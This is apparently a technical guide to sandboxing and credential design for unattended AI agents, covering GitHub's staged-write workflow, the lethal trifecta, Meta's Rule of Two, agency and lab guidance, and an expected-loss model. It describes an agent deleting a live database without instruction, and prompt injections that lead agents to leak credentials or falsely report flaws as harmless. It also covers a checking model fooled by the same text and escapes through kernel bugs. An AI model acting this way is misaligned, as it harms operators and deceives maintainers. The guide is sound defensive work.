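Before the write jobs run, a second model checks the agent's proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and other violations. It has no write permission, and the workflow stops unless it judges the proposals safe. This model can catch some attacks that the fixed checks miss. But its input includes the agent's output and the original prompt, so it may read the same hostile text as the agent and make the same kind of mistake.

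GitHub uses a related method for the notes that agents keep between runs. It divides runs into four levels of trust and stores each level's notes separately. A run that handles a stranger's issue can read notes from more trusted runs, but those runs never load what it writes. This would keep malicious instructions in an issue from reaching a more trusted run through the notes, though they could still reach the next run at the same level.

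In Tracekit Box, the agent works on a copy of the project and can return its work only as a patch, a list of proposed edits. A trusted program on the host accepts or rejects each file before writing any of them. Files that could run code later, such as workflow files and Git settings, need explicit consent. The copy leaves out Git's own folder, so the agent can't plant a hook there.

A team may still want to test the patch, which means running code that the agent wrote. Ghosh's example workflow therefore uses three jobs. One runs the agent with access to the model key, another runs the agent's code with no secrets, and a third holds the token for changing the repository but runs none of the repository's code.

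### Threats outside GitHub's design

GitHub relies on the runner's kernel, container software and hypervisor, and states that its other guarantees may not hold if one of them fails. The agent's container shares the virtual machine's kernel with the containers that hold the model key and the tool credentials. A kernel bug such as Copy Fail could therefore expose those credentials even if the agent never escapes the virtual machine. The write tokens would normally still be safe on GitHub's hosted runners, because the write jobs run on separate machines, but a team's own server may run several jobs on one machine and lose this protection.

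The threat model also excludes side channels and covert channels, through which programs pass information indirectly, such as through timing. This is a reasonable limit for a public project's bug reports, but it would matter more if the agent's machine also handled secrets that the agent must never learn.

Checks on the agent's text can miss a secret that is disguised or in an unfamiliar format, so keeping secrets away from the agent is safer than searching its output for them. Operators also have to set the limits and lists correctly. If a workflow reads private data, a setting that GitHub's strict mode rejects can let that data reach a public repository or log.

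GitHub acknowledges that an agent can still write something that seems legitimate but is wrong for the situation. A hostile issue might lead version B to report that it reproduced a nonexistent fault, or that a real security flaw is harmless. Such a comment would pass the checks because it has the right form, contains no secret or forbidden link, and stays within the one-comment limit. A maintainer who trusts it could then close the issue.

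## Choosing the isolation for a given task

The best-known rules for securing agents are based on what an agent can read, reach and change, but they do not specify how strong its sandbox must be. Advice on containers and virtual machines comes mostly from companies and laboratories that run or attack agents. An operator has to combine these rules with that advice, because the right boundary depends on the task's credentials and input as well as its host.

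### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can write text that makes an agent with all three collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for agents, which provided all three by itself because it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests.

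Vendors promptly fixed the flaws behind almost all the attacks of this kind that Willison collected, usually by closing the route through which data left. They can't do that for a team that combines tools from different sources. Willison also distrusts products that promise to detect the attacks, because detecting 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on Chromium's Rule of 2. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

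- A: it can process untrustworthy input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Property C covers deletions and payments as well as messages, so the rule applies to both sabotage and theft. In Meta's example, a spam message could make an email assistant forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by running it without private data, or by letting it send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

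An agent may also change its combination during a session. It could search the web first and open internal systems later, provided it permanently loses its outside connection in between. Any hostile text it has read stays in its context, but it can no longer send anything to the attacker.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session must not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Nobody can approve actions during a nightly job, and Meta admits that background processes are hard to fit into the rule. A staged write may be a reliable enough check for a single comment, since ordinary code enforces the limits.

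The PocketOS agent appears to have had only properties B and C, because no attacker was involved. The Rule of Two would therefore have let it run unattended, yet it deleted the live database. Meta states that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw (2025), objects to a different combination, A and C, which Meta's diagram marks as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, version B of the nightly job could flood the project with comments.

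Neither Willison nor Meta specifies how strong a sandbox has to be, although Meta's count depends on it. Suppose version B runs on the build server in an ordinary container with no credentials. It has properties A and C, but if the agent escapes through a kernel bug, it also gains property B, because the release job's signing key is on the same machine.

### Guidance from governments, laboratories and NVIDIA

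The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the five, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, they suggest considering other solutions, including dropping processes of little value. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are.

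On isolation, the agencies recommend segmenting systems to limit how far damage can spread, putting high-risk agents in separate domains, and denying agents write access to logs. They don't mention containers or virtual machines in these recommendations, so an operator could claim to follow them with anything from a Docker container to a separate physical computer.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists least privilege and isolation among the themes of the replies to NIST's January request for information. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), a NIST manager said in May that she expected a cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, with sets of controls tailored to different kinds of AI system.

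Laboratories that test agents give more specific advice. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers Docker for getting started, Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines) for more complex environments, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Technical leads and senior officials choose among them case by case. METR, which also tests AI models, lets its staff set isolation to "standard" or "strict" for each task, as its *hardening high risk evals* describes. "Strict" doesn't always mean a separate kernel, because some installations don't offer Kata Containers, which would provide one, according to METR's *sandbox network isolation*.

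NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* on 30 January 2026, according to NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page. The guidance requires three controls for coding agents: limits on network connections, no file writes outside the workspace, and no writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. The red team says the required controls block the simple attacks it has seen in practice, but acknowledges that kernel bugs remain a danger because these agents run arbitrary code by design.

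That guidance assumes a developer who can approve exceptions. An unattended job has to refuse them instead.

A newer post, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, draws on six months of tests. NVIDIA's red team accepts Docker, the company's own OpenShell or a virtual machine for running commands, if the operator hardens it against escape. The team ranks the sandbox second in importance, after control over who may use the agent and before network limits and the handling of secrets.

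| Guidance | What it counts or requires | Strength of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Willison | Private data, untrusted content, a way to send data out | Not specified |
| Meta | At most two of three properties in a session | Not specified |
| Six government agencies | Low-risk tasks, least privilege, segmentation | Not specified |
| AISI | Limits on tools, host access and network | Virtual machines for high-risk tests |
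| METR | A level of isolation for each task | Kata Containers in some installations |
| NVIDIA, January 2026 | Limits on network connections and file writes | Separate kernel recommended |
| NVIDIA, newer post | Access control, sandbox, network limits, secret handling | Hardened Docker, OpenShell or a virtual machine |

### A procedure for choosing

An operator can make this decision in five steps. The order matters because the first two steps can make the task itself less dangerous. A team that starts by comparing sandboxes may put an agent in a well-isolated virtual machine but give it an access token it never needed.

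1. Fix the actions if possible. If people can write the commands in advance, or reduce the model's part to one label from a closed list, the task no longer needs an agent. When only part of the work is predictable, a script can do that part and pass on the rest.

2. Remove or narrow each credential. For every key, the operator should ask what the worst single request with it could do. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), the company warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. If the agent can't do without a credential, a credential proxy can hold it, and the key should expire when the job ends.

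3. Find out who can write the input. This includes web pages, attached files, outside packages and notes from earlier runs. If strangers can write any of it, the operator should assume that some run will eventually follow their instructions. Trusted input makes that much less likely, but an agent can still overstep on its own.

4. List what else an escape would reach. The list should cover other jobs, stored keys, the cloud account attached to the machine and any internal network it can contact. It should also cover the harness and the model key if they run on the same host. Moving the task to an empty machine may be easier than protecting everything on a crowded one.

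5. Choose the boundary.
   - A hardened container is enough for a fixed script that meets the four premises. It can also be enough for an agent on a dedicated host that the operator destroys after the task.
   - gVisor suits programs that process hostile files but make few system calls, and hosts that can't start virtual machines. NVIDIA's red team prefers it to a shared kernel but considers its guarantees potentially weaker than those of full virtualization.
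   - A virtual machine is the right choice when strangers can influence a model's shell commands and the host holds anything worth protecting.

Operators should also check how many tasks share each virtual machine, because containers in the same machine share its kernel, as Vercel's *MicroVMs vs. containers for running AI-generated code* points out.

### Six tasks

The table applies the procedure to six common tasks. The credential column gives the arrangement after the operator has narrowed access.

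| Task | Can people fix the actions? | Credential | Can strangers write the input? | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup with a powerful key | Yes | One key to read the data, another that can add backups but not delete them | Only as stored data | Hardened container |
| Resizing uploaded images | Yes | None | Yes | gVisor or a microVM, without a network |
| One-call classifier | Yes, except for the label | Model key and a narrow token, both held by the script | Yes | Hardened container |
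| Issue-triage agent | No | Model key behind a proxy, and one staged comment | Yes | A new microVM for each issue |
| Coding agent on a private repository, without a network | No | None in the sandbox | No, apart from outside libraries | Hardened container on a dedicated host, or a microVM on a shared one |
| Web-reading agent with a deployment token | No | None for the agent, and the token in a separate job | Yes | MicroVM for the agent |

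The backup task holds the most dangerous key but needs only a hardened container. Its commands are fixed and it treats the database's contents as data, so hostile code has no obvious way in. The larger risk is that a faulty script or a stolen key deletes the backups, and a virtual machine would not prevent either. Splitting the key's permissions between two keys guards against the kind of loss that PocketOS suffered.

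The image resizer, by contrast, needs no credentials, but a hostile file could exploit its image library. Resizing is mostly calculation, so running it in gVisor shouldn't slow it much. If the library were memory-safe, a hardened container would be enough.

A coding agent without network access still has to call a model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The harness can make those calls from outside the sandbox and pass commands in, as AISI's toolkit does. The agent's patch is untrusted, so the team should test it in the same kind of sandbox before merging it.

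The agent with the deployment token has all three of Meta's properties, and nobody approves its actions. The operator should divide the work between an agent without the token, which reads the web and proposes a release, and a separate job, which checks that the proposal names a build the team has already reviewed. As the six agencies advise, a person should approve the deployment if a bad one would do serious damage. If the team can't divide the work, it shouldn't run the task unattended, even in a virtual machine.

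### An expected-loss example

A rough calculation can show which measure deserves attention first. All the figures in this example are invented. An agent runs 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year. Hostile text reaches it in 0.1% of those runs, and 1% of the hostile texts succeed:

18,250 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1825 compromises a year

The agent is compromised an average of 0.1825 times a year, or about once every five and a half years. It holds a token that would let an attacker do $200,000 of damage. If every compromise leads to that loss, the average loss is 0.1825 × $200,000 = $36,500 a year.

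The agent runs in an ordinary container, and 5% of compromises lead to an escape. If taking over the host would cost the company $500,000, the expected loss is 0.1825 × 0.05 × $500,000, or about $4,600 a year. If the host belongs to a shared cluster where the attacker could do $20 million of damage, the expected loss is $182,500 a year.

Suppose a virtual machine reduces the share of compromises that reach the host from 5% to 0.1%. The table gives the expected yearly loss under each arrangement.

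| Arrangement | $500,000 host | $20 million cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Token and ordinary container | $41,063 | $219,000 |
| Token removed, ordinary container | $4,563 | $182,500 |
| Token kept, virtual machine | $36,591 | $40,150 |
| Token removed, virtual machine | $91 | $3,650 |

On the $500,000 host, removing the token saves eight times as much as adding the virtual machine, but on the cluster the virtual machine saves almost five times as much as removing the token. If the virtual machine costs $15,000 a year in engineering time, it is clearly worth the money on the cluster but not on the smaller host, where it saves less than $4,500.

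The number of runs, the share of hostile texts and their success rate affect the risks to the token and the host equally. An operator who doesn't know how many attacks to expect can therefore still tell which risk is larger by comparing the token's value with the host's value multiplied by the chance of escape. With a 5% chance of escape, the two risks are equal when the host is worth $4 million. For the $500,000 host, they are equal when the chance is 40%. The chance could well have been higher than that on a host left unpatched after a flaw such as Copy Fail became public, so which risk is larger may change from one week to the next.

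The calculation leaves out runs in which the agent exceeds its authority without an attacker's involvement. If that happened once in 10,000 runs and each case cost the token's full value, the expected loss from the token would rise by $365,000 a year, and the virtual machine would prevent none of that increase.

The average loss also doesn't show how rare the worst loss is. On the cluster, the ordinary container would fail about once in 110 years. The company would lose nothing there in nearly every year, but a failure could cost it $20 million. A company that couldn't survive that loss should pay more to avoid it than the average alone would justify.

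### Always use a virtual machine

Some engineers would skip most of this analysis and give every automated task a virtual machine. Starting one can take a fraction of a second, and NVIDIA's red team notes that virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time spent on model calls. An hour of an engineer's time spent on the analysis may cost more than a year of slightly slower nightly jobs.

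The best argument for this policy is that people misjudge how much isolation a task needs, and tasks change. A team may correctly decide that version A can run in a container, and six months later somebody adds screenshot previews without reconsidering that decision. If every task has its own kernel, that oversight is less likely to endanger the signing key. A uniform policy is also easy to check.

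A virtual machine takes work to set up and patch, and it can hide the task from the company's security monitoring. For a script that compares text with keywords, it may add almost no protection. Vercel sells microVM sandboxes, but it advises that code a team has reviewed and deployed through its normal process doesn't need one.

The policy can also give a team false confidence, so it works as a default for agents only if the team still examines each task's credentials. For fixed scripts, the policy is reasonable if the company already has the infrastructure, but expensive otherwise.

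### Credentials first

Most of the known incidents support engineers who would start with credentials. Neither the Comment and Control attack nor the PocketOS deletion involved an escape. NVIDIA's red team kept finding four weaknesses in the agents it tested, and none was a missing hypervisor. They were poor control over who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, unrestricted network access and readable secrets.

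The red team's tests also suggest that network limits alone can't protect a secret the agent can read. In some tests, the limits stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, so they persuaded the agent to reveal them in the chat. Credentials could also leak through Version B's public comments.

Past incidents are a biased guide, though, because attackers tend to use the easiest route, and a readable token is easier to exploit than a kernel bug. As teams remove the tokens, more attackers may turn to the kernel. Some tasks, such as the image resizer, have no credential to remove. On a shared host, an escape can also expose a neighbouring job's credentials. NVIDIA ranks the sandbox above secrets.

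Teams should still usually narrow credentials first. Narrowing a token can take minutes, and it also limits the damage when the agent makes a mistake. The exception is when the host is worth far more than the token, as in the cluster example. In that case, a team that can make only one change this week should move the agent.

### A hardened container on a disposable host

Others argue that a hardened container is enough if the machine around it runs only one task and is then deleted, because an agent that breaks out would find nothing else on the machine. Anthropic provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without approval for each action, and NVIDIA's red team accepts hardened Docker as one option.

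This holds only if the host is empty, with no stored keys, no cloud account that its programs can use, and no route to the company's internal network. The harness and the model key should be on another machine. The operator also has to enforce network limits from outside the host, since code that controls the host could switch off a firewall running there. After each task, the host has to restart from a clean image.

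A rented cloud server that meets these conditions is normally already a virtual machine, so a hypervisor separates the agent from the team's other systems even if the team never chose one. The disagreement with engineers who always want a virtual machine is then about whether the agent needs a second one inside the first. A second would add little if the outer machine holds only the task.

The build server in the nightly example fails these conditions because it compiles releases and keeps a signing key. The team can run version B in a microVM on that server, or in a hardened container on a rented machine that the team deletes after each issue.
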